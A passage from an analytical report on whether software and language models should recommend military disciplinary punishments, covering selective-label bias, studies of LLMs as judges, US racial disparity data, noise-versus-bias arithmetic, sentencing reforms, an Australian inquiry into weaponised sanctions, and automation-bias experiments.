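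The researchers left out cases that ended without a prison term, so their system learned how long to imprison people but not whether to do so. A military model trained only on cases that ended in punishment would likewise not learn whether to punish, although a discipline officer may leave a trivial infringement unpunished.

Armed forces also have to control what goes into the model. *Large Language Models*, an article by the US Air Force lawyer DeLaCerda, explains that military law offices may put controlled information, which includes many personnel and law enforcement records, only into systems that the Defense Department has approved for it. Even in an approved system, prosecutors and defence lawyers in the same service must not see each other's prompts. Removing sensitive details is unreliable because some are easy to miss, and the model's draft becomes less useful as the facts become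 vaguer.

### Who gets into the records

All three designs depend on records of cases that somebody chose to pursue, which creates the problem of selective labels. Suppose two units of the same size each have 50 identical incidents of late return from leave. One commander charges 40 of the soldiers and the other charges 10. A naive model estimates that the first unit has four times as much offending, when only the commanders' charging decisions differ.

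Selective charging can also distort the usual sentence. Suppose each unit has 10 serious incidents and 40 minor ones, and that officers everywhere fine soldiers five days' pay for a serious incident and one day for a minor one. The first unit charges all 10 serious incidents and 30 of the minor ones, so its average fine is two days' pay. The second charges only the serious incidents, so its average is five days. The second unit looks harsher even though it is more lenient, and a model that uses "unit" as a feature could recommend heavier fines there for the same conduct.

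The size of the problem varies with the offence. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026), a study of how language models rate urban areas, sorts Chicago crime records by how far they depend on policing. Police learn of nearly every homicide, while recorded drug and trespassing offences largely show where officers were working. The military equivalent might be a missing rifle, which an armoury check should reveal, versus disrespect to a sergeant, which is recorded only if someone reports it. To correct the error, developers would need information about incidents that did not lead to charges, such as duty logs and records of informal counselling, rather than more cases from the same commanders.

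A model can also make errors when it uses one feature as a proxy for another. Rank is a legitimate consideration when it reflects responsibility, since a sergeant who abandons a post has usually betrayed more trust than a new private. But rank may also reflect how closely superiors watch someone. Time in rank is even more ambiguous. A corporal may have spent eight years at that rank because of an earlier punishment, a shortage of sergeant positions, or a long parental leave. A model that adds a penalty for long time in rank could punish one corporal again for an earlier offence and another for taking parental leave.

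Deleting a troublesome feature may not remove its influence, because other details can carry the same information. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, neighbourhood names alone changed seven language models' safety ratings, and the changes tracked the share of Black residents. A unit's name, a home town or a job title could have a similar effect in a military file.

Changes in the law also make old cases misleading. Scantamburlo and colleagues compare the problem to testing a pregnancy kit on teenagers and then selling it to middle-aged women. The earlier error rate carries over only if the new users resemble the old ones. In Australia, junior authorities that the 2021 Act later abolished held most of the summary hearings in 2014. A developer can either keep those cases and mix two systems of punishment, or drop them and have much less data. The government's 2026 bill could change the rules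 again.

Once officers start using a tool, its advice influences the decisions that become its data. Suppose the tool recommends a five-day fine in 100 similar cases, and 80 officers accept it. The next year's median will be five days whatever the other 20 decide. The fines will vary less and the tool will appear more accurate, even if five days was already too harsh. To detect this, a force could have officers record a provisional decision before they see the advice, and could withhold advice in a random share of cases. Developers could then compare new recommendations with judgments that the tool had not influenced.

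### Tests of language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on the real war crimes case of a Yugoslav general. The researchers varied whether precedent supported upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, and GPT-4o decided the case 100 times. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, while only about 40% of the judges did. GPT-4o behaved more like the law students who had done the same exercise.

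Posner and Saran's later experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute about which state's law should govern damages after a car accident. One version applied a firm rule, the law of the state where the accident happened. The other applied a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's original designers took to be the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs.

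| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The models differ so much that older results are a poor guide to current tools. GPT-4.1's 50% average is also misleading, because the model got every case under the standard right and every case under the rule wrong. It seems to have chosen the state where the parties lived, whatever the law required.

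The judges' score probably understates their ability. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard has only one correct answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also tended to avoid the law that capped the injured woman's damages, perhaps because they were trying to do justice. They chose it in only 31% of their cases, but would have chosen it in 46% if they had followed the experiment's definition of the law.

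For summary discipline, the results suggest that a capable model can apply a stated rule to a messy file very reliably. They reveal less about how well it could set a punishment, which is a matter of degree. Indifference to sympathy was a strength in these experiments because sympathy was legally irrelevant, but an Australian officer deciding a punishment must consider the offender's personal history and health. A model that ignored these factors would consistently recommend unlawful punishments.

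*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. The study uses that average as a minimum benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence.

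The benchmark favours any decision-maker that stays near the middle. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average sentence is 6 years, and the judges differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that always answered "7 years" would differ from that average by only one year, even though it never read the file. The result is good evidence that the models could reduce noise, but it does little to show that their sentences were right.

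*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, compared the sentences language models chose with those courts imposed in real cases. The two correlated strongly and were similarly severe. The models' sentences were also consistent across repeated runs and between models. A language model could therefore plausibly flag an unusual punishment for a second look, if it were first tested on military cases.

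A larger test a year earlier, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results. It created 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese judgments by changing details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or the judge's age. It tested 16 models, most of them small or mid-sized and without the step-by-step reasoning of newer systems. With randomness set to its minimum, changing an irrelevant detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average, and 14 of the 15 models in that comparison showed systematic bias. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average and were mostly harsher.

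Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits as well as the law. The level of the court was among the features with the strongest effect. Hu and colleagues had suggested that, because serious cases go to higher courts, a model may associate a higher court with a heavier sentence even when the facts are the same. A military model could make the same association with the seniority of the officer hearing the case. The best current models may make errors of a different size, but a force could use the same method to test any model it wanted to buy.

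Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal arguments could significantly affect every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. This matters for administrative sanctions, where a member's main defence is often a written reply. If one member has a lawyer's help and another writes alone, a model might recommend different outcomes for the same conduct. Officers may be swayed in the same way, so a fair test would give both the model and the officers strong and weak replies based on the same facts.

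### What stable answers would show

The simplest test of a language model is to submit the same file many times. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) did this with 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed which party they named as the winner, even with randomness set to its minimum. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's 200 correct answers show that later ones can be much more consistent, at least on a question with a clear answer.

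Repeated runs can show whether two commanders who submit the same file will get the same advice, but not whether the advice is right. A program that recommended three days' pay for every offence would be perfectly consistent. Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs are closer to asking the same person repeatedly than to collecting 200 independent opinions. Any systematic error will recur in every run and in every unit that uses the model.

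Rewording the file is a harder test, because two officers will rarely describe an incident in the same words. A stable result would show that the advice depends on the facts and not on an officer's prose style. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 older models on questions about the ordinary meaning of words, with each question worded nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario gave the same judgment in all nine wordings. GPT-5, by contrast, still followed the law every time when Posner and Saran changed its instructions to reveal the experiment and ask it to consider sympathy directly.

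Testers also need to change the facts themselves. A model is biased if it changes a fine because of the soldier's name, and it is also faulty if it ignores a missed guard duty. Before the test, someone has to decide which facts should affect the fine, and this is not always obvious. *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) tested two early open models on Polish theft cases. It treated the number of children a defendant had as legally irrelevant and counted its effect on the sentence as bias. White, however, wants software to take a soldier's dependants into account. A change in the recommended fine because of a soldier's children could therefore count as bias under the paper's approach but as correct under White's.

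## What military records show about inconsistency and bias

White's case for software assumes that commanders often treat similar cases differently. Military records can only partly test that assumption. American records show large racial gaps in who faces investigation and punishment, and an Australian public inquiry heard that some commanders abuse administrative sanctions. Neither source measures noise directly, because that would require several commanders to decide the same case.

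### Racial gaps in American records

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the US Defense Department to look for racial, ethnic and gender disparities in military justice and to identify their causes. CNA, a research organisation, produced two reports for the department. *How to Use Administrative Data* (Kraus, Clelan et al., 2023) is a guide to interpreting the records. It defines a disparity as a difference in outcomes between groups, of which bias is only one possible cause. Bias can be individual, as when an officer's prejudice affects a discretionary decision, or institutional, when a rule or practice consistently harms one group regardless of who applies it.

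*Exploring Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in the Military Justice System* (Kraus, Clelan and colleagues, 2023) analysed records of active-duty enlisted members from fiscal years 2014 to 2020. The table shows the share of white and Black members who reached each stage, without adjusting for other differences between the groups.

| Service | Investigation (white / Black) | Nonjudicial punishment (white / Black) | Court-martial (white / Black) |
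|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 6.1% / 11.8% | 11.8% / 18.6% | 0.6% / 1.2% |
| Marine Corps | 2.9% / 5.7% | 10.4% / 15.4% | 1.3% / 2.6% |
| Air Force | 1.6% / 2.6% | 5.8% / 10.3% | 0.7% / 1.1% |
| Navy | 2.0% / 3.9% | Too little data | 0.3% / 0.5% |
| Coast Guard | No data | 5.7% / 7.3% | 0.5% / 0.8% |

The figures are better for comparing groups within a service than for comparing services, because the services recorded different events. For example, the Army's nonjudicial figure counts proceedings, while the Air Force's counts only cases that ended in punishment. The Army's investigation data also cover slightly later years, 2017 to 2021.

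Some of the gap could come from differences in rank, job or education. Kraus and colleagues therefore fitted 107 statistical models that compare members who are alike in these respects and in others, such as home region, family status and earlier punishments. The results are odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A Black soldier's odds of nonjudicial proceedings were 0.186 ÷ 0.814, or about 0.23, and a white soldier's were about 0.13, a ratio of 1.71. After the adjustments the ratio was 1.70, so the other factors explained almost none of the Army's gap. In the Air Force they explained some of it, and the ratio fell from about 1.87 to 1.66.

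Adjusting for earlier punishments may hide bias. If commanders punished Black members too readily in the past, a model that treats those punishments as neutral facts will understate present bias.

The next table gives adjusted odds ratios for Black members compared with white members. The first three columns of figures cover the whole enlisted force, and the last covers only members whose court-martial reached a verdict.

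| Service | Investigation | Nonjudicial punishment | Entry to the court-martial process | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 0.79 |
| Marine Corps | 1.98 | 1.54 | 1.82 | 0.99 |
| Air Force | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.54 | 0.63 |
| Navy | 1.84 | Too little data | 1.83 | 0.54 |

In the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, Black members were much more likely than comparable white members to enter the military justice system. Courts-martial then convicted them no more often, and in the Air Force clearly less often. The Army and Navy conviction figures are less certain, and the Marine Corps figure shows no real difference. The Coast Guard had too few cases for this analysis.

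Kraus and colleagues suggest that commanders and prosecutors may have brought weaker cases against Black members. If officers charge one group on weaker evidence, more of that group's cases should fail at trial. Some other results are consistent with this explanation. Among airmen tried after an investigation by their own command, or one of unknown type, the odds ratio for conviction was 0.21, compared with 0.63 after a professional investigation, although the lower figure is statistically weak. Black soldiers were also more likely than white soldiers to appeal against nonjudicial punishment, with an odds ratio of 1.36. But offences are grouped in the models into a few broad types, such as "drug" and "military-specific", so the cases may have differed in ways that the models don't account for.

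Once a commander or court had found someone guilty, race made little difference to the type of punishment. The odds ratios for losing rank after nonjudicial proceedings were 0.98 in the Army and 0.99 in the Air Force. There were exceptions, such as a ratio of 1.19 for restriction in the Air Force. However, the models recorded only whether a punishment included a penalty such as a fine, not its size, so a fine of one day's pay counted the same as a fine of ten days' pay.

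A tool that recommends punishments would come into use only after the largest known disparities had already arisen. If commanders charge Black soldiers more readily than white soldiers for the same conduct, a tool that recommends identical fines for everyone charged would make punishments more consistent, but Black soldiers would still pay fines more often.

If individual prejudice caused the gaps, they should be widest where commanders have the most discretion. Kraus and colleagues tested this by comparing military-specific offences, where they assumed discretion is high, with drug and sexual offences, where they assumed it is lower. In Army nonjudicial proceedings, the odds ratio was 1.65 for military-specific offences and 2.15 for drug offences, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Air Force courts-martial fitted the theory better, with ratios of 1.78 and 1.25. These mixed results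 count against individual prejudice as a simple explanation, but they do not rule out bias in deciding whom to investigate or in the rules themselves.

Hispanic and non-Hispanic members mostly had similar outcomes. In the Army and Marine Corps, though, Hispanic members were more likely to enter the process for a general court-martial, the most serious kind, with odds ratios of about 1.27.

Women were much less likely than men to enter the military justice system. In the Army, women's odds of being investigated were 0.63 times men's. Kraus and colleagues note that people readily accept this gap as evidence that men commit more offences, but disagree about what a racial gap means. The records can't settle either question, because nobody knows how many members of each group broke the rules.

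### What the records leave out

Kraus and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to establish bias from such records alone. They could not rule it out either, because disparities remained after every adjustment. Besides the problem of selective labels, the records of nonjudicial punishment were seriously incomplete, although nonjudicial punishment affected 8 to 31 times as many people as courts-martial did.

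| Service | Nonjudicial records supplied | Fiscal years | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 186,313 | 2013–21 | Punishments not linked to individual offences |
| Marine Corps | 69,981 | 2013–21 | No details of the punishment |
| Air Force | 40,324 | 2013–21 | Only cases that ended in punishment; offences entered as free text |
| Coast Guard | 5,238 | 2013–21 | Only guilty findings; reduction in grade the only punishment shown |
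| Navy | 4,636 | 2021 | One year only |

The Army's collection is far larger than Australia's, but a developer would still struggle to train a model on it. If a soldier was demoted after being late and insulting a sergeant, the file would not show which offence led to the demotion.

Researchers also could not follow a case from start to finish, because each service's investigators, commanders and courts used different case numbers or none at all. In the Marine Corps, 26% of court-martial cases lacked an identifier for the accused. Navy clerks entered race in several ways, including the misspelling "caucasion".

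Newer systems may fix some of these problems. The Department of the Air Force replaced its database in spring 2024 with one meant to track a case from beginning to end, and the Navy's new court-martial system became fully operational that July.

Nonjudicial punishments still far outnumber courts-martial. In fiscal year 2025 the Air Force imposed 3,357 nonjudicial punishments and tried 314 courts-martial. The US Navy reported 6,220 nonjudicial punishments and 170 courts-martial for the same year. Both services publish the race of people who faced courts-martial, but their statistical tables do not break down nonjudicial punishments by race.

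In the Air Force's figures, 83 of the 302 accused (27%) were Black. In the Navy's, at least 41 of 170 (24%) were Black, and the Navy did not know the race of another 39. Between 2014 and 2020, Black members made up 17% of enlisted airmen and 19% of enlisted sailors. The racial gap has therefore probably persisted, but this comparison is crude because it sets recent cases, some involving officers, against an older count of enlisted members and does not adjust for any other factors.

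Even with better data, the services would have to judge how large a disparity must be to count as bias. Kraus and colleagues report no scientific or social agreement on this. They advise the services to choose several criteria in advance, including the number of people affected, and to publish results regularly instead of waiting for a scandal. They also warn that equal outcomes do not prove a fair process; a commander could, for example, ignore everyone's evidence equally.

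### Noise by design

Records of group differences show little about how much individual decision-makers disagree. In *Military Sentencing Under a New Paradigm*, notes for a talk on court-martial reform, Captain Reyes argues that military sentencing has always been noisy, partly because of its rules. Reyes gives no figures for the spread of sentences but explains where the variation comes from.

Sentences vary partly because different people set them. A panel of officers might sit for one trial and never meet again, while a military judge sentences regularly. In other cases, the accused agrees on a sentence in a plea deal with the convening authority, the commander who sends a case to trial. Reyes concludes that much of the disparity did not come from judges, so a reform aimed only at judges will not address it.

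These bodies also pursue conflicting aims. By law, they must reflect the seriousness of the crime, deter others, protect the public, rehabilitate the offender and, in some cases, return the person to duty. Suppose a sailor steals from a shipmate. A sentence meant to deter the crew might include confinement, while one meant to return the sailor to duty might not. Reyes says that courts-martial have been pursuing different aims, like shooters aiming at different bullseyes.

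Finally, the services disagree about which offences are serious, and prosecutors and commanders make different charging decisions on similar facts. Reyes describes courts-martial, but conflicting aims and uneven charging probably affect summary discipline at least as much, since one commander often makes most of the decisions. Not all of this variation is noise in the strict sense, because leniency toward a soldier who is likely to reform may be what the law is meant to produce. A developer would have to decide which aim the software should serve before anyone could judge whether its advice was consistent in the right way.

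### How less noise can mean more error

Noise and bias contribute to error separately, and a standard formula shows how:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the actual punishments and the right one. The bias is the average punishment minus the right one. The variance, which measures noise, is the average squared difference between each punishment and the average punishment.

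Suppose five commanders impose fines of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days' pay in the same case, when the right fine is 4. Their errors are −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6. The squares of these errors add up to 60, so the mean squared error is 12. The average fine is 6 days, which gives a bias of 2 and a squared bias of 4. The variance is 8, which added to the squared bias gives the mean squared error of 12.

The table shows what happens if a tool changes their decisions.

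| Situation | Fines (days' pay) | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Tool recommends 6; everyone follows it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tool recommends 9; everyone moves halfway | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 | 12.25 | 2 | 14.25 |
| Tool recommends 9; everyone follows it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

In this example, a tool that recommends the commanders' own average removes the noise, leaves the bias unchanged and cuts the error by two-thirds. Any single recommendation within about three and a half days of the right answer would produce less error than the commanders' independent decisions. But a tool that makes every commander take 9 days' pay more than doubles the error, even though it removes the noise. Even if the commanders move only halfway towards that recommendation, their error is larger than when they decided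 alone.

Nobody can fill in the whole table, because there is no agreed right answer. Before introducing a tool, a force could still measure the variance by giving many commanders the same written cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a "noise audit" in *Noise* (2021), a book Reyes recommends. To estimate the bias, the force would need a standard for the right punishment, perhaps from a panel of experienced officers and lawyers who had agreed on each case in advance.

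The formula also has a moral limitation, because it gives equal weight to a fine that is two days too high and one that is two days too low. A soldier with a family to support would consider the excessive fine worse, and a force could reasonably decide to count excessive punishment more heavily.

### Sentencing ranges without machine learning

The United States has changed its rules to try to make court-martial sentences more consistent. In 2015 the Defense Department's Military Justice Review Group recommended that judges decide all sentences except in capital cases. It also proposed sentencing parameters. A board would issue interim guidance, study sentences for four years and then write fuller guidelines. Congress adopted part of the plan in 2016 and went further in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The chief trial judges of the services drew up the parameters, and the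 President approved them in July 2023.

For each offence that has a parameter, the rules set a range of confinement. The judge must choose a sentence within that range unless specific facts justify going outside it, and must record those facts in writing. For offences that vary too much for a range and have no close equivalent in civilian law, the judge considers a list of criteria instead.

Reyes says the new sentencing system began on 27 December 2024, but the Department of the Air Force says judges must decide the sentence if all the offences occurred on or after 28 December 2023. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, because the act became law on 27 December 2021 and delayed these changes by two years. As the department's wording implies, the new rules do not automatically apply to someone convicted of offences committed both before and after the 2023 cutoff.

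The reform is much narrower than its name suggests. The parameters limit confinement, but not fines, reductions in rank or discharges. They bind judges, but place no similar limit on the prosecutors and commanders who negotiate plea deals. If a deal departs from the range, a judge can reject it only if it is plainly unreasonable. The parameters also do not apply to nonjudicial punishment.

The ranges are also broad, partly because of poor data. Courts-martial used to give one sentence for all of a person's offences, so the board could not tell how much of the confinement was for each offence. It also could not reconstruct which facts had mattered or what the sentence was meant to achieve. Developers of a machine-learning model would face the same problem. They might not notice it, because a model will produce a precise figure from almost any set of past cases, whereas a broad range makes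 the uncertainty visible.

There is little evidence of the sentencing parameters' effects. The Department of the Air Force says the parameters make sentences more consistent and predictable, but its annual report gives no figures to support this. The department likens them to the federal sentencing guidelines used in civilian courts, but Reyes resists the comparison because the military ranges leave judges more freedom. The law requires the board to measure whether the parameters work.

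If sentences for assault now vary less, it will be difficult to tell why, because several things changed at about the same time. Judges took over sentencing from panels, the sentencing ranges came into force, and specialist prosecutors took charge of the most serious offences. Researchers could compare cases under the new rules that have a range with those that have only criteria, since judges decide both. The comparison would be imperfect because the offences differ, but it would help to separate the effect of the ranges from that of judge-alone sentencing.

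### Administrative sanctions as weapons

Australian evidence raises a different concern, that some commanders deliberately misuse sanctions. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Royal Commission into Defence and Veteran Suicide, a public inquiry, found that the administrative side of military justice lacks transparency and gives commanders a great deal of discretion. The Commission "heard instances of that power being abused". These accounts show that abuse occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

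The Commission also found that members who had been involved in the military justice system were at greater risk of suicide. This does not prove that the process caused the extra risk, because trauma or mental illness may lead to both misconduct and suicidal thoughts. The Commission called for research into the connection.

Three of its recommendations concern how commanders impose administrative sanctions. Recommendation 30 asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force to open an inquiry by the end of 2024 into the "weaponisation" of the administrative system, and to consider how to hold commanders accountable for misusing it. Recommendation 31 would require Defence to consider a member's mental health before recommending termination on the ground that keeping the member is not in the service's interests. The Defence Force's 2024 directive already instructs officers to weigh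 any mental health condition in cases of serious misconduct, but Recommendation 31 would cover every termination on this ground.

Recommendation 32 would give members terminated on the "interests" ground a merits review, in which the reviewer asks whether termination was the right decision as well as a lawful one. The Inspector-General's office would conduct the first review. The Commission also asked the government to consider a further, fast-track review by an independent tribunal.

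Elsewhere the Commission wanted less discretion. It recommended a presumption of discharge for members found to have engaged in certain kinds of sexual misconduct, and mandatory discharge for those convicted of sexual offences, subject to legal advice. The second proposal resembles one of White's "absolute" triggers, and software could easily apply it after a conviction. Recommendation 31 would be hard to automate because an officer must judge, for example, how far post-traumatic stress explains a soldier's outburst.

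The IGADF began its inquiry on 16 August 2024, more than three weeks before the Commission delivered its final report. Besides inviting submissions, IGADF (2026) added questions about weaponisation to the focus groups in its routine unit audits between February and June 2025. This allowed it to hear from people who might not have volunteered a complaint.

The Australian Department of Defence announced the end of the inquiry on 27 May 2026. Alvaro, in *Weaponisation of military justice system inquiry handed down to Defence*, counts 20 recommendations, including the mandatory legal review and other safeguards described earlier. The first, given in Global Military Justice Reform's *Australian "weaponisation inquiry" report issued* (2026), is that the force should consider disciplinary action first when conduct may be an offence under the Defence Force Discipline Act. If commanders follow it,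 more cases will go through a process with a defined charge and stronger safeguards, and fewer will depend on broad judgments about the service's interests. Disciplinary records would also become more complete, though for some years they would not be comparable with older ones.

According to The Nightly's *Inquiry to probe ADF sexual violence as part of sweeping royal commission*, the government's response to the Commission included more frequent audits of military justice and a directive creating a presumption of discharge for sexual misconduct. Audits could show whether commanders apply that presumption evenly, but they are less likely to show why a commander acted against one member and not another.

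### Whether a tool would expose misuse or lend it authority

Software could help expose misuse by showing patterns that nobody sees in individual files. The Royal Commission wanted Defence to identify officers who impose disproportionately many administrative sanctions and members who repeatedly face military justice processes. In the United States, Kraus and colleagues similarly recommended systems to hold leaders accountable for how they use discretion. Both proposals could be carried out with a reliable database and someone willing to investigate, without software that recommends punishments.

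Sanction counts can mislead, however. A commander who takes over a troubled unit may have good reason to impose more sanctions, and some units will have high counts by chance. If 200 units of the same size imposed an average of four sanctions a year each and differed only by luck, about ten of them would still impose eight or more in a typical year. A high count is therefore a reason to read the files, but it is not evidence of abuse.

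A commander who deliberately abuses the process may also have an ordinary number of actions on record, because driving out one sergeant takes only one termination notice. To detect this, the system would have to look at timing and context. It could alert an outside reviewer when an officer starts action against someone who recently complained about that officer, or when a unit overlooks conduct in several people and then sanctions one of them for it. The second check would work only if the unit had recorded the conduct it overlooked, which few units have much reason to do.

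A tool that guides or recommends decisions could make misuse harder to challenge. For example, under the alcohol policy that White proposes to turn into software, a commander who dislikes a soldier could enter a disputed argument outside a bar as the soldier's third alcohol-related incident. The program would correctly apply the rule and display "termination notice required". The commander would have abused the process by making that entry, but the notice would appear to come from neutral software. Before accusing the commander of unfairness, the soldier would have to explain why an accurate application of the policy is wrong.

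The same program could make abuse easier to prove if it kept a permanent record of the evidence for each entry, any later changes and every search the officer made before acting. If the commander first entered "no alcohol involved" and changed it after seeing that no notice was required, a reviewer would have strong evidence of bad faith. But the record would offer little protection if only the commander or the commander's superiors could see it.

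The risk therefore depends heavily on who controls the facts and who can inspect the log. Before a force lets commanders use a tool in termination decisions, it should give the member a copy of the entries and a chance to dispute them, and let a reviewer outside the chain of command see the full history. Without these safeguards, software would probably do more to make a determined abuser's decisions look legitimate than to expose the abuse.

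## What experiments show about people checking algorithmic advice

White's proposal relies on the officer to notice and correct the software if it applies the wrong rule or recommends an unsuitable punishment. Checking a tool's facts, rules and recommendation before deciding is called human verification, and it can fail in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Under-reliance, which researchers often call algorithm aversion, means rejecting advice that was right. Experimenters have looked for both in judges, officials, students and survey volunteers. The participants closest to commanders were West Point cadets, whose task was to identify aircraft.

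### Judges who received a risk score

One of the most thorough tests in a working court ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the person must pay cash bail to be released before trial or can leave on a "signature bond", which requires no payment. The Public Safety Assessment uses age, criminal history and the current charge to estimate whether the person will miss court or be arrested again, and a local formula turns its scores into a recommendation. Researchers randomly selected half of the hearings, and commissioners saw the scores and recommendation only in those.

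An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. It also found tentative signs that the score made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full trial found a modest effect on decisions and none on outcomes. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference came from more people receiving bail of $500 or less. Of the people whose commissioners saw the scores, 28% were accused of new offences before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed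 court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. The rest would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided, so even perfect advice could have achieved little. Similarly, better advice about when to impose three days of extra duties would not reduce reoffending in the military if the extra duties do not change how soldiers behave.

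In the latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the score made the decisions themselves more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: imposing bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and releasing someone who was then arrested again. The first is hard to count because nobody can observe how someone given bail would have behaved without it.

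Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose 75 of every 100 people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners release 50 of them without the score and 53 with it, they impose unnecessary bail on the other 25 and 22. The researchers can observe the 50 and the 53 but not the 75. They don't need to know the 75 because it is the same in both groups, so three more successful releases mean three fewer unnecessary bail decisions.

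When commissioners saw the score, they agreed with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but their overall error rate did not change. They still rejected the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases, and there was no sign that seeing it helped them identify bad advice. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the commissioners imposed, as would following Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers tested on the same information.

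Whether the commissioners were better than the score depends partly on how much each error matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a clear advantage for the commissioners only if an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that weight, the data were inconclusive.

In a sister trial in Utah, judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Unlike judges in the other trial, they were generally harsher than the score's recommendations. In the 9,855 cases described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges set cash bail although the tool recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. Among only the cases where the tool recommended release, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time when they could not see the score and 72% when they could. In both trials, the advice moved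 decisions slightly towards the tool's recommendations, whether those were harsher or more lenient than the judges' own decisions. The review *Man and machine* likewise concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score is incomplete advice because it estimates only what a person would do if released. A judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would be arrested again with or without bail, and others would not be arrested in either case. Bail would prevent a new arrest for a third group and cause one for a fourth. A commander who sees "high risk" beside a soldier's name has the same problem, since the label doesn't show whether detention would help.

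### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Research on automation bias in national security has used much quicker judgments. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Australia, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

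People were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. In one survey, over-reliance on AI was greatest among people who knew a little about the technology and lower among those who knew more. The survey predates the widespread use of chatbots, so the proportion of people at each level of knowledge has probably changed.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier aircraft, for which participants could check the advice against a guide.

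| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the civilians did barely better than guessing between the two possible answers in practice, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for motivation or the three years between the surveys.

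Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-reliance much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. It is based on 516 cadet trials, which is nearly every easier trial with AI advice, since 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice 44% of the time, for a total of about 519. A cadet who correctly said "hostile", received the advice "hostile" and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected the advice. The result for wrong advice is more useful, because switching to a wrong answer is an error however the trials are counted.

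### How a reviewer can make a good tool worse

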